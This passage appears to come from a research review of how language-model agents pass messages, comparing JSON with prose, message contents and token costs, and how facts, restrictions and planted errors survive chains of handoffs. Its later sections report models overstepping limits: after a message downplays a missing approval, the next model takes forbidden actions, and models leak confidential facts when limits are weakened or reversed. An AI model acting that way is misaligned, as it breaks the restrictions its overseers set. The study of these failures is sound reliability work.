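Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 by .txt, a company with an interest in the outcome. He argued that the prompts were not matched. He traced Llama 3 8B's score of below 10% on the last-letter task to a prompt that told the model it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing any fields. He then reran the three reasoning tasks on the same model with better prompts. Constrained output scored 78% against 77% for unconstrained output on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

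These results are too weak to prove Kurt's claim that constraints improve performance. The four-point lead on the last-letter test amounts to six of 150 questions, on one model. The reruns do show that a reasonable prompt can remove the harm from constraints. They also show that the prompt can matter more than the constraint. Without any constraint, changing from the prose prompt to the JSON prompt raised the last-letter score from 66% to 73%, a larger gain than the constraint produced.

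A later test by Tam and colleagues, which used GPT-4o mini with a newer interface that enforces a complete schema, points to the same conclusion. With the schema enforced, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.2% when the prompt only asked for a format, 87.0% in JSON mode and 94.6% in prose. Across all three reasoning tasks, the enforced schema beat both of the looser JSON methods, and on the last letters task it also beat prose. These results are hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that stricter formats harm performance more.

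The original claim holds only in a narrower form. A format harms reasoning when it leaves the model no room to reason before it answers, or when the model is too weak to produce the format reliably. Later designs therefore separate reasoning from formatting. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model reason in free text until it writes a trigger token, and only then switch on constrained decoding. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the JSON call and has models choose their tools in ordinary language.

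### Compact messages and structured messages

Another argument for replacing prose is that other formats may use fewer tokens. In *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) divided the text needed to answer a question between two models and had them exchange messages. In one condition, the prompt also encouraged the models to choose a format other than natural language. The most quoted result is a 72.7% reduction in tokens with no loss of quality.

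That figure comes from one pairing on one question set, in which GPT-4 opened the conversation with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The compact format cut the average conversation from 346 tokens to 94. In the other five combinations of models and question sets, the saving ranged from 9% to 41%. The saving was larger here largely because the prose conversations were long. Two copies of GPT-4 used only 145 tokens to discuss the same questions in prose, and 115 in the compact format.

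Messages in the models' own formats had an "@" before the recipient's name, a short label for the kind of message and a few words of content. These formats resembled KQML, a language designed for software agents in the 1990s, so Chen and colleagues also had two copies of GPT-4 use KQML's fields, once in its original notation and once as JSON. Each cell below gives the final answer's score, which measures its overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1, followed by the average number of tokens.

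| Message format | HotpotQA | WikiHop | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.69 / 145 | 0.50 / 238 | 0.43 / 241 |
| Chosen by the models | 0.76 / 115 | 0.52 / 146 | 0.43 / 142 |
| KQML | 0.76 / 314 | 0.53 / 368 | 0.28 / 343 |
| KQML fields as JSON | 0.71 / 346 | 0.53 / 291 | 0.22 / 385 |

The JSON conversations took between 1.2 and 2.4 times as many tokens as prose. They also halved the score on NarrativeQA, where each model had half a book. The savings therefore came from leaving out pleasantries and repetition, which a prompt can request in any format. A fixed schema can still save tokens, as the study of the LDP protocol reports for its structured messages. The self-chosen formats have no schema, so a program could not validate them or reliably extract a field.

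Choosing a good compact format also takes some skill. When GPT-3.5 opened the conversation, its messages were often too short, and the answers were generally as good as those from prose messages or slightly worse.

### Small models and JSON by request

The strongest recent evidence against structured messages comes from *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026). The paper tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to about four bits per parameter and run on a home computer, in a pipeline of five roles. A refiner restated the task, a planner wrote steps, a worker solved the task, a checker reviewed the solution, and a judge gave the final answer.

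The pipeline solved 45.0% of GSM8K mathematics problems when the roles exchanged JSON and 82.0% when they exchanged plain text. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 56.0% with JSON and 81.7% with plain text. The plain-text version also used about a third as many tokens, 3,098 per mathematics problem compared with 8,688.

The JSON condition relied entirely on the prompt to get valid JSON. Prajapati and Mohite put the share of malformed output at 30 to 40%. If a message failed to parse, the software passed on the raw text, so the next role received fragments of JSON mixed with reasoning. If 35% of messages were malformed and failures were independent, all four handoffs would be intact in only 18% of runs. The experiment did not use constrained decoding, which would have prevented most of these errors. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against asking a 7B model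 to write JSON than against sending it JSON.

The experiment changed more than the notation. The JSON scores come from 200 mathematics problems and 50 programming tasks, while the plain-text scores come from 500 and 164. Prajapati and Mohite also rewrote every role's instructions for the plain-text version, adding cues such as numbered steps and labelled sections. Neither difference could plausibly account for the 37-point gap.

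Instructions alone had a large effect elsewhere in the same study. A single direct call scored 75.0% on GSM8K. The best arrangement, in which the model answered and then reviewed its answer, scored 86.2%, but its first call scored 85.4% before any review. That first call used the same model as the direct call with a different prompt, so most of the apparent benefit of a second call came from a better first prompt. The first call alone also scored higher than the plain-text pipeline, with roughly an eighth of the tokens.

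### Why structured messages gain more from better prompts

A second recent result seems to favour structured messages. Bai and Shi tested their three grades of message on teams of Qwen3.5-9B with its extended reasoning switched off. They then used two optimisers to improve each team's instructions automatically. MAS-GEPA has a larger model read the records of failed attempts and rewrite one agent's instructions at a time. MAS-MIPRO tries combinations of proposed instructions and worked examples. Each score below is the mean across two benchmarks, HotpotQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and four ways of arranging the team.

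| Instructions | Free text | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| After MAS-GEPA | 22.8% | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| After MAS-MIPRO | 21.3% | 23.4% | 24.1% |

Structured messages gained the most under both optimisers, improving by 4.3 and 6.3 points, compared with 1.6 and 0.1 for free text. Bai and Shi attribute this to the shared structure, which makes each agent's state and evidence explicit, so that an improvement in one agent's instructions is more likely to reach the next agent.

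Despite their large gains, structured teams had only caught up with free text after MAS-GEPA, because they started lowest. After MAS-MIPRO they finished 2.8 points ahead, but much of that lead came from a single cell, where one arrangement rose from 28% to 48% on HotpotQA. Excluding that cell for both formats reduces the lead to about one point. The scores move in steps of one point on HotpotQA and two on LiveCodeBench, which suggests roughly 100 and 50 questions per cell, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

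This result is consistent with Prajapati and Mohite's. With hand-written instructions, their structured format scored 37 points lower than free text. Bai and Shi's teams also did worse with structure before their instructions were tuned, though only by 3 points, and their headline numbers measure how much each format improved after that. A plausible reading of both results is that structured messages give a small model more to learn than free text does, and that instructions and examples can teach it. A designer with a small model and no time to tune it therefore has reason to prefer plain text, but structure carries little risk if the designer can enforce the schema or optimise the prompts.

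The gains also depended on the task. Under MAS-GEPA, structured teams improved by an average of 6.5 points on HotpotQA, where agents must pass evidence to each other, and by 2 points on LiveCodeBench. Bai and Shi suggest that once a program exists, the tests determine its score and the surrounding message matters less.

The three example messages differ in content as well as format. All three report that two film directors are both American. The free-text version gives the evidence and the answer in a few sentences, while the two structured versions add a confidence rating, the next step and a list of the reasoning steps. A difference in results between formats could therefore come from these extra items, which the sender could also have written in prose.

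### Learning the format

A designer can let the system learn a format instead of choosing between these formats in advance. In *Optima* (2024), repeated rounds of training changed how models wrote to each other. Messages grew longer in the first round as accuracy rose, then became shorter in later rounds while accuracy continued to improve. This order suggests that the models first learned what was worth communicating and then how to compress it.

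In *Learning Optimal Message Representations for Agentic Communication*, Gupta, Bastos and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) treat the choice of format as a variant of a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. Their method, OPTiMACS, learns which representation suits the task, and they report significant improvements on collaborative problem-solving benchmarks without losing efficiency. However, adapting the format makes oversight harder, because a handoff check written for one schema would have to recognise each format the system might select.

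### Five answers to the question of what to send

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of content. It uses Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two settings.

In the *split-evidence* setting, two models had to answer a question using ten paragraphs. Each model received five paragraphs, only one of them relevant, and the two took turns writing. In the *sequential* setting, a planner wrote a plan, a critic reviewed it, a refiner revised it and a solver answered. The sequential tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and common-sense questions.

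| What the sender passes on | Split evidence | Sequential pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including its reasoning | Costly, not the best | Most tokens at every size, clearly behind the best |
| Whatever it writes with extended reasoning off | Good | Weak |
| Its conclusion only | Much weaker | Fairly good |
| A brief summary | Good in some 8B runs, worse in larger models | Good in some 8B runs, worse in larger models |
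| Its work product only, such as the plan or critique | Often the most accurate, at about three times the tokens | Competitive in larger models, weaker at 8B |

A bare conclusion works in one setting and fails in the other because the receivers need different information. In the pipeline, the order of roles already establishes that the text reaching the refiner is a critique of a plan, and what the refiner should do with it. In the split-evidence setting, suppose the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood share a nationality, and one model has a paragraph about Derrickson while the other has one about Wood. Neither can answer alone, so the first model can justifiably conclude only that its evidence is insufficient. The second model needs the fact that Derrickson is American and a request for Wood's nationality. This is a natural-language version of Chu and Shen's connector problem.

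Sending only the work product succeeded but took more turns, because the messages contained only facts and nothing to indicate that the exchange was finished.

Switching off extended reasoning changes the message, but it also reduces the thinking the sender does before writing. That may be why it failed in the pipeline, where the planner and critic have to produce something useful. Sending everything is a cleaner test of whether a receiver benefits from seeing the sender's reasoning, and here the receiver did not benefit.

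### A message with an action, a state and a result

From these results, Huang and colleagues designed PACT, a protocol under which each model reasons as it likes but passes on only three fields. *Action* states what the sender has done or what the next model should do. *State* gives the evidence or observation behind the message. *Result* is the output itself. The potassium handoff could become:

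```
ACTION: Reporting a blood result. Please review this patient's medicines.
STATE:  Sample taken at 08:40, reached the laboratory late, not repeated.
RESULT: Patient 4471, potassium 6.1 mmol/L.
```

The saving grows with the length of the conversation, because each model rereads the shared history. If every turn adds m tokens, the models reread m × n(n − 1)/2 tokens of earlier messages over n turns. For messages of 1,000 tokens, that is 6,000 tokens over four turns and 28,000 over eight. Halving the length of each message also halves this total.

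Huang and colleagues compared PACT with three existing arrangements. In Chain of Agents, each model reads only the message before it. In TextMAS, the models write free text and keep the whole history. In Multi-Agent Debate, four models answer, criticise each other for three rounds and vote. On HotpotQA with the 8B model, PACT scored 69.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer and used 6,704 tokens per question. Multi-Agent Debate scored 69.6 with 13,520 tokens, Chain of Agents 68.6 with 7,281, and TextMAS 59.5 with 9,384.

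The pattern in the sequential setting was similar. With the 32B model, PACT averaged 73.7% accuracy and used 19,083 tokens. Debate was about as accurate, at 73.6%, but used 99,676 tokens. TextMAS was less accurate, at 68.0%, and used 32,762 tokens.

Larger models used PACT more efficiently in both settings, but they were not always more accurate. On HotpotQA, the 8B model scored 69.9, the 14B 56.8 and the 32B 61.5, and most rival methods also scored lower with the larger models. The score is based on word overlap, which penalises a correct answer that is longer than the reference, so the lower scores may reflect the larger models' style more than their ability to pool evidence.

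To see which fields mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them in turn, using the 8B model on HotpotQA:

- Without the action, the score fell from 69.9 to 64.9.
- Without the state, it fell to 65.2.
- With only the result, it fell to 64.3, and token use rose by 12.9%.

The HotpotQA test set used here has 7,405 questions, so drops of five points are well beyond sampling noise. Removing both fields did little more harm than removing either one alone, which suggests that a request helps mainly when the receiver can also see the evidence behind it. The last condition used extra tokens, which shows that a shorter message can lead to a longer conversation.

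Huang and colleagues did not compare the labelled message with an ordinary sentence containing the same action, state and result. Their experiment therefore supports sending those three things, but it cannot show whether labelling them made any difference.

They also applied the idea to two programming tools, OpenHands and SWE-agent, using Qwen3-14B on 500 real software faults. Software required a short summary at each turn and deleted the surrounding prose from earlier turns, but kept tool calls and their results. In OpenHands, the number of faults fixed rose from 97 to 115, and tokens per fix fell by 10%. In SWE-agent, fixes fell from 128 to 121, and input tokens fell by half. Neither change in the number of fixes is clearly larger than chance, but the reduction in SWE-agent's input is substantial. SWE-agent runs a single model by default, so the messages went from the model to its own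 later turns, and the result is more about managing a long history than about communication between specialists.

### Facts that only one member holds

In the split-evidence questions, a model can usually recognise what to share, because the question names the person or place in the model's paragraph. A *hidden profile*, a design psychologists devised to study human committees, removes that help. Every member knows the facts that favour a wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among the members.

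Groups of language models often fail to pool facts that only one member holds. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B failed to do so in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, and Li and colleagues found the same failure in experiments presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

These failures occur before message format becomes relevant. Each model sees shared evidence that already points to an answer, and little in that evidence suggests that the model's own private fact matters or that another model may hold one. A rule to send only conclusions would make this worse, because the models' initial conclusions agree and are wrong. PACT's state field would help only if the sender put the private fact in it. Required fields for private facts would make messages longer, and many of those fields would contain nothing useful.

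### What a final answer can hide

Nearly all of these experiments score the final answer rather than the messages, so they do not penalise a message for dropping facts that the question did not need. In a longer chain, the next task may depend on one of those facts, so some researchers track the effects of format over six hops. Even the experiments here that use pipelines with several handoffs score only the final answer, so a wrong answer does not show which message caused the error.

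The experimenters also did not test whether the receiver responds differently to a false value in a valid record than to the same falsehood in prose. The structured format might make a model more likely to accept the error, or more likely to detect it.

The models tested also limit these findings. Most were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the 2024 experiments used systems that are now far behind the best. Gemini 1.5 Flash already handled prescribed JSON fields without loss on GSM8K in 2024, so the penalty for structure probably shrinks as models improve. Better models are less likely to fix the hidden-profile failures, because a model can write flawless JSON and still fail to identify information that only it has.

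## Experiments on chains of handoffs

In a chain of relays, each model usually sees only the previous message, so later models can't recover a fact lost at one hop. The amount lost varies widely between experiments, mostly because the stages have different tasks. Some relays only copy a message, while others must work something out and report it, or turn what they receive into something new, such as a ratio, a summary or a page of analysis.

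### Copying twelve facts six times

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how accurately a chain of language models copies facts. A program wrote short briefs about invented software migrations, incidents and deliveries. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as the owner of a ticket, a port number, a deadline or a forbidden step. The first model rewrote the brief in an assigned format, and each later model received only the previous message and had to restate all of it in the same format. After every step, a grading model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

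Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose, with no instructions about precision;
- instructed prose, in which the relay had to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word;
- JSON with six fixed keys (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions);
- triples, which are lines of the form subject, predicate, object;
- key-value lines, with a separate key for each fact.

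The strong relay, DeepSeek-v4-flash, copied 100 briefs almost perfectly. After six hops, fact recall was 0.973 or higher in every format. Instructed prose, which used one sentence asking for precision instead of a schema, scored 1.000, and JSON scored 0.998. The formats differed more in token use. Instructed prose took 143 tokens per message, 26% fewer than JSON's 194. The model also used hidden reasoning tokens before writing, an average of 139 per hop for instructed prose and 574 for JSON. With those included, instructed prose used 63% fewer tokens than JSON.

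Relays in real systems often perform other tasks, so Zeng also had the strong model identify the most urgent item before copying each message. The messages grew by 24 to 53%, but recall after six hops changed by less than two points in every format.

The weak relay was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50 of the briefs. Here the format mattered a great deal.

| Format | Recall after hop 1 | Points lost over the next five hops | Recall after hop 6 |
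|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed prose | 0.962 | 14.5 | 0.817 |
| Triples | 0.819 | 20.7 | 0.612 |
| JSON | 0.800 | 4.7 | 0.753 |
| Key-value lines | 0.765 | 14.2 | 0.623 |

Free prose lost 21.8 points over the same five hops, the most of any format.

JSON lost most of its missing facts in the first conversion. An average of 9.6 of the twelve facts survived that step, compared with 11.5 for instructed prose. Five hops later, the averages were 9.0 for JSON and 9.8 for instructed prose. The weak model had trouble sorting a prose brief into fields, but once a fact was in a field, the next relay usually copied it.

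At these rates, JSON would overtake instructed prose between the ninth and tenth hops. Instructed prose lost 2.9 points per hop and JSON lost 0.94, so the initial gap of 16.2 points shrank by about 2 points per hop and would close after 8.3 more hops. Zeng labels this crossover an extrapolation because no chain ran beyond six hops, where instructed prose was still about 6 points ahead (the 95% interval runs from 1 point behind to 13 ahead). By the crossover, both formats would also retain only about 72% of the facts, which is too few for most tasks.

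Zeng suggests that JSON drifted slowly because a fixed set of keys gives each fact a stable place. The results for key-value lines support this, since they lost about as many facts as JSON at the first hop but then drifted three times as fast. But Zeng tested only one fixed schema, so the model's familiarity with JSON could also explain the difference.

Checking the syntax would not have caught these losses, because only 1% of the weak relay's JSON messages were invalid. The rest were well-formed but had missing or wrong facts. The 1% failure rate is much lower than the 30 to 40% that Prajapati and Mohite saw with a 7B model, probably because their model had to solve a problem and write JSON in the same response.

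Zeng proposes, but did not test, having a strong model write the first record and cheaper models pass it on. Of the facts that were correct after the first JSON hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth, so recall might stay near 0.94 if a strong model encoded the brief. It could be lower, because the facts the weak model encoded correctly may have been easier to copy than the rest.

### A planted wrong name

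Zeng also tested whether structure protects against a false value. After the third hop in the weak relay's chains, a program replaced one owner's name with a plausible name from outside the brief, for example changing "Felix Okafor" to "Hassan Petrov". The altered message and an unaltered copy then each went through three more hops. The replacement was possible in 164 of 200 chains because the name was already missing from the others.

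The wrong name survived to the end in 97% of JSON chains and in every chain of instructed prose. Key-value lines had the lowest rate of any format, 83%, but they tended to lose correct names too. Across formats, the true name survived in 86 to 100% of the unaltered copies, so the weak relay copied true and false names about equally well.

No relay could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief implied who the owner was. A relay could have detected a total that disagreed with its parts, but Zeng did not plant an error of that kind. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The evidence for this is stronger for triples, where the data rule out a loss of more than 3 points, than for free prose, where they rule out only a loss of more than 13.

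### When copying means rewording

Results were much worse for chains of translation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both larger than Zeng's weak relay. A judge model then measured the share of claims in the new text that the original supported.

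The loss depended heavily on the intermediate language. With Llama on news articles, the score fell by an average of 0.004 per round trip through French and 0.018 through Thai. In the harshest test, each round took the text through four other languages and used both models. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, the original supported only about 5% of the claims in the final text.

One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000 in the article, and after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. A search for "50,000" would have found the number every time, even though it no longer referred to the car's value. Zeng saw a milder form of this with the weak relay, where the exact wording of a fact sometimes survived even though the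 grader could no longer answer the question about it.

Mohamed and colleagues slowed the drift with stricter prompts and with a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. With the temperature near zero, Llama's score dipped during the first two round trips through French and then stayed level, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Randomness alone does not ruin a chain, though, because Zeng's strong relay lost almost nothing at 0.7.

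The two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of rewording from that of weak models. Later evidence shows that strong models also damage text when they have to change it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Three of the best models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, through errors that were few but severe.

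### Handing over rules that a model has to discover

In all these experiments, the first message already contained everything the last model needed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) studied chains in which the models first had to discover the information.

Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts an operation that the player must complete correctly within three moves, or the game ends. The game does not explain any of this, or even state the goal. Each attempt, or *life*, scores from 0 to 5 marks. The starting position changes every time, so a memorised series of moves is useless to the next player, but the rules still apply.

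In one arrangement, a single model played eight lives and kept its full history. In the other, eight models played one life each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough room for the rules, since Liu's own notes had a median length of 253 characters and all six tested models averaged at least 4.6 marks with them.

Every model did worse in the chain than with its full history. Over the last four lives, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 4.41 marks with its full history and 3.77 in the chain, while the weaker gpt-5.6-terra averaged 3.07 and 2.40. The notes lost between 19 and 48% of what a model gained from its history. After eight lives, most chains had reached the level that a single model reached after about four.

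Liu then used two more arrangements to separate three possible causes. In the first, each new model received the complete record of all earlier lives and no note. In the second, each player still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record. The table shows how many marks each cause accounts for in the ten games where each model's loss was largest.

| Cause of the loss | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-astra | gpt-5.6-terra |
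|---|---|---|---|
| A new model takes over | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Compressing the record once | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Writing each note from the last note | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |

Changing the model caused little or no loss. For the two stronger models, the largest loss came from summarising a summary. These losses are larger than usual because they come from the ten worst games, but the pattern also holds across all 56 games, where letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost.

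A summary of a summary loses more because the writer has to decide what matters before anyone has worked out the rule. Suppose the brightness of a lamp shows where to set a dial. A player may see only one setting in its life, so the brightness looks like decoration and the player leaves it out of the summary. A later player sees a different setting and leaves it out too. The two observations together would reveal the rule, but no model ever has both. Similarly, none of the three private bits in the theory of messages gave any information about the answer on its own.

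A hospital pipeline could fail in this way if each weekly summary left out a raised potassium result because the sample was probably late. By the third week the results would form a pattern, but a model could detect it only if it still had all three.

The notes support this explanation. When gpt-6.1-sol stated a rule correctly in one note, the rule was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. When a rule was missing from a note, it appeared in the next one only 14% of the time. In games that the model could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing, because the first note could already include the answer.

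Adding structure to the notes did not help. Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. On its ten worst games, it scored 1.57 with the ledger and 1.65 with an ordinary note of the same length. A ledger has no category for observations that nobody recognises as important. Lengthening the ordinary notes to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

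Instructions to the writer can work when the rule is already known. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested memories written from material that contained both a governing rule and a wrong conclusion. As the space for the memory shrank, models with no special instructions kept the conclusion and dropped the rule, and the share of trials in which a later reader could recover the right answer fell from 46% to zero. Writing the source rule first kept that share between 56% and 82%. A bad memory could also be worse than an empty one, because readers repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials but always declined to answer when the memory was empty.

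### Summaries that keep the facts and lose the restrictions

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from real research sessions that a finding survives a single summarising step only 57% of the time, although this figure includes findings the model had no use for. What a summary drops also matters. In the potassium handoff, a short summary could keep the value 6.1 but drop the warning that nobody has repeated the test, and that warning limits what the prescribing model should do with the value.

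*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 36 invented scenarios from offices, medical administration and similar settings. Each transcript mixed ordinary facts with limits on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". A judge model scored how well the handoff preserved each item, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

| Model | Limits, ordinary handoff | Limits, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
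|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

Under the 25-word budget, 25 to 39% of the limits disappeared completely, but none of the facts did. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treated the limits as background, so they relabelled the limits as instructions, but this made little difference.

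The experiments also included chains of three hops. When each later model received the whole previous message, the additional loss of limits was too small to distinguish from chance. When it received only part of the message from memory, the survival score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Leaks of private information did not always increase, because the private fact was sometimes lost along with its limit at later hops. Counting only leaks could therefore make a chain that lost the fact appear to have protected it.

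The wording of a limit strongly affected what the next model revealed. GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 35 of 48 outputs when the message said "use discretion", but in only 2 of 48 when it said that the fact was confidential. When the message was a record that correctly listed the permitted audiences for each fact, the model revealed the fact in none of 48 outputs. When the experimenters reversed the list's entries, it did so in 44 of 48. The structured message passed on wrong values about as effectively as correct ones, as with Zeng's planted name.

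A message can also weaken a restriction while still mentioning it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested office tasks in which a reviewer correctly noted that an approval was missing. In their example, the next message calls the missing approval a formality, and the model that follows asks to send the document anyway.

After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of messages no longer presented the missing approval as a reason to stop. When the compression preserved the schema, the figure was 27.8%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of a schema, because the procedures also differed in their framing and number of hops. One model wrote each simulated chain in a single response, so these were not real handoffs between models.

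Sun and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by repairing 64 damaged messages and giving the original and repaired versions to the same models. The repairs restored the instruction to stop, the missing requirement, who could grant it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop also brought them to zero, but restoring only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. The rate without repair was high partly by design, because the acting model had instructions to treat the message as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. Even so, the test suggests that a schema with a field for the missing approval should also have a field that says whether work must stop.

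### A false figure in a financial report

In most pipelines of specialists, each stage turns its input into a different kind of text. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in such a pipeline. A researcher model extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a 300- to 500-word report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each model after the first read only the previous model's text, so the reviewer could not see the filings.

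After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then tried to find the errors at every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
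| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Their illustration shows how an easily checked error becomes harder to check as it is worked into prose. Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the first message gives it as $71.2 billion, an error that one look at the filing would still expose. The analyst then reports that costs rose by 8.3%, a number that appears in no filing and can be checked only by calculating it from two other figures. The writer adds that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames the supply chain. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound because the explanation is consistent with the reported numbers.

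The error also reverses the conclusion. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, costs actually fell by about 4%, to $63.1 billion, and there were no headwinds to explain. If a later summary kept only the phrase about headwinds, readers would have no number to compare with the filing.

Disguise probably explains only part of the fall in detection, because an altered figure also goes undetected if the writer leaves it out. When Singh and Pawar later ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, 39.3% of the altered figures were missing from the final reports. Omitted and disguised figures both count as undetected, although only a disguised figure can mislead a reader.

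A better judge catches more errors, up to a point. When given the researcher's figures, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. The models caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a profit margin that jumps by ten points looks odd, while $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. Without the filing, even a very capable model cannot tell which of two believable numbers is correct.

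Errors can shrink along a chain when later models have something to check them against. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran chains on general-knowledge topics in which every model saw the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models removed some correct material. These models could draw on knowledge from their training, which would not help with a company's latest accounts or a patient's blood test.

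### Checks at each handoff

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline. The first had no checks. In the second, a program compared the finished report with reference values. In the third, the same program ran after each of the first three stages and attached a correction for the next model whenever it found a wrong number.

| Measure | No check | Final check | Check at each handoff |
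|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment does not establish this, because the final check ran after the last model had finished and nothing acted on its result. It could not have lowered the number of errors, so the difference between 60.7 and 58.4% must come from variation between runs.

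A fairer comparison would let the final check send the report back for revision. The earlier detection results suggest this could remove many errors, since a similar program still found 67.1% of the altered figures in the reviewed reports. The revising model would also have to find and rewrite any conclusions that depended on the wrong figures. Correcting errors early avoids that work, which is a good reason to check early even if a final check finds most of the wrong numbers.

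The checks also had the advantage that the program already had the correct values. Most working pipelines would have to find these values in the filings and could get some wrong.

Quality fell from 4.44 with the final check to 3.93 with checks at each handoff. Singh and Pawar attribute most of this drop to incomplete corrections. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next model dropped the false number but did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Only one in 266 was a false alarm, so false alarms do not explain the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain. The versions with no check and with a final check produced their reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28, which is more than the 0.23 between no check and checks at each handoff. The score also measures internal consistency without reference to the filings, so a fluent report built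 on a false number is not marked down.

### Why the formula for several checks fails

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive. The three checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7% of the altered figures, so they take the chances of escaping each check to be 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3%. They then multiply:

```
0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106
```

This predicts that 10.6% of errors would escape all three checks. In fact, 23.1% did, more than twice the prediction.

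Multiplying is valid only if each rate after the first describes the errors that escaped the earlier checks. The published rates cannot mean that. If the second check had caught 51.7% of the errors that escaped the first, the total would have reached at least 88%. The rates make sense as shares of all 346 figures. On that reading, the first check caught 261, and the other two together added only 5. The correct calculation uses the chance of escaping the later checks after escaping the first, which was 80 out of 85:

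```
0.246 × 0.941 = 0.231
```

Errors that escaped one check nearly always escaped the next, which is unsurprising because the same program ran each time. If it could not match "$71.2 billion" with "71200" at the first handoff, it would probably fail at the second too. *Maat* (2026), a system that tests handoffs against written contracts, is based on a related objection to multiplying success rates across stages. Later models build on earlier errors, so success at one stage is not independent of success at the next. A second check is more likely to find new errors if it works differently from the first.

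The formula also appears closer to the final outcome than it should. Singh and Pawar compare its 10.6% with the 16.2% of altered figures that remained in the final reports, and attribute the gap to rounding and number formats. But 16.2% is 56 figures, while 80 had escaped every check, so at least 24 of those 80 must have dropped out of the text without being caught.

For similar reasons, the falling catch rates greatly exaggerate how quickly errors become impossible to find. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text by the third check, so that check could not have caught many more than that. The three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the figures still present at each stage, so detection does get harder once the numbers are in prose.

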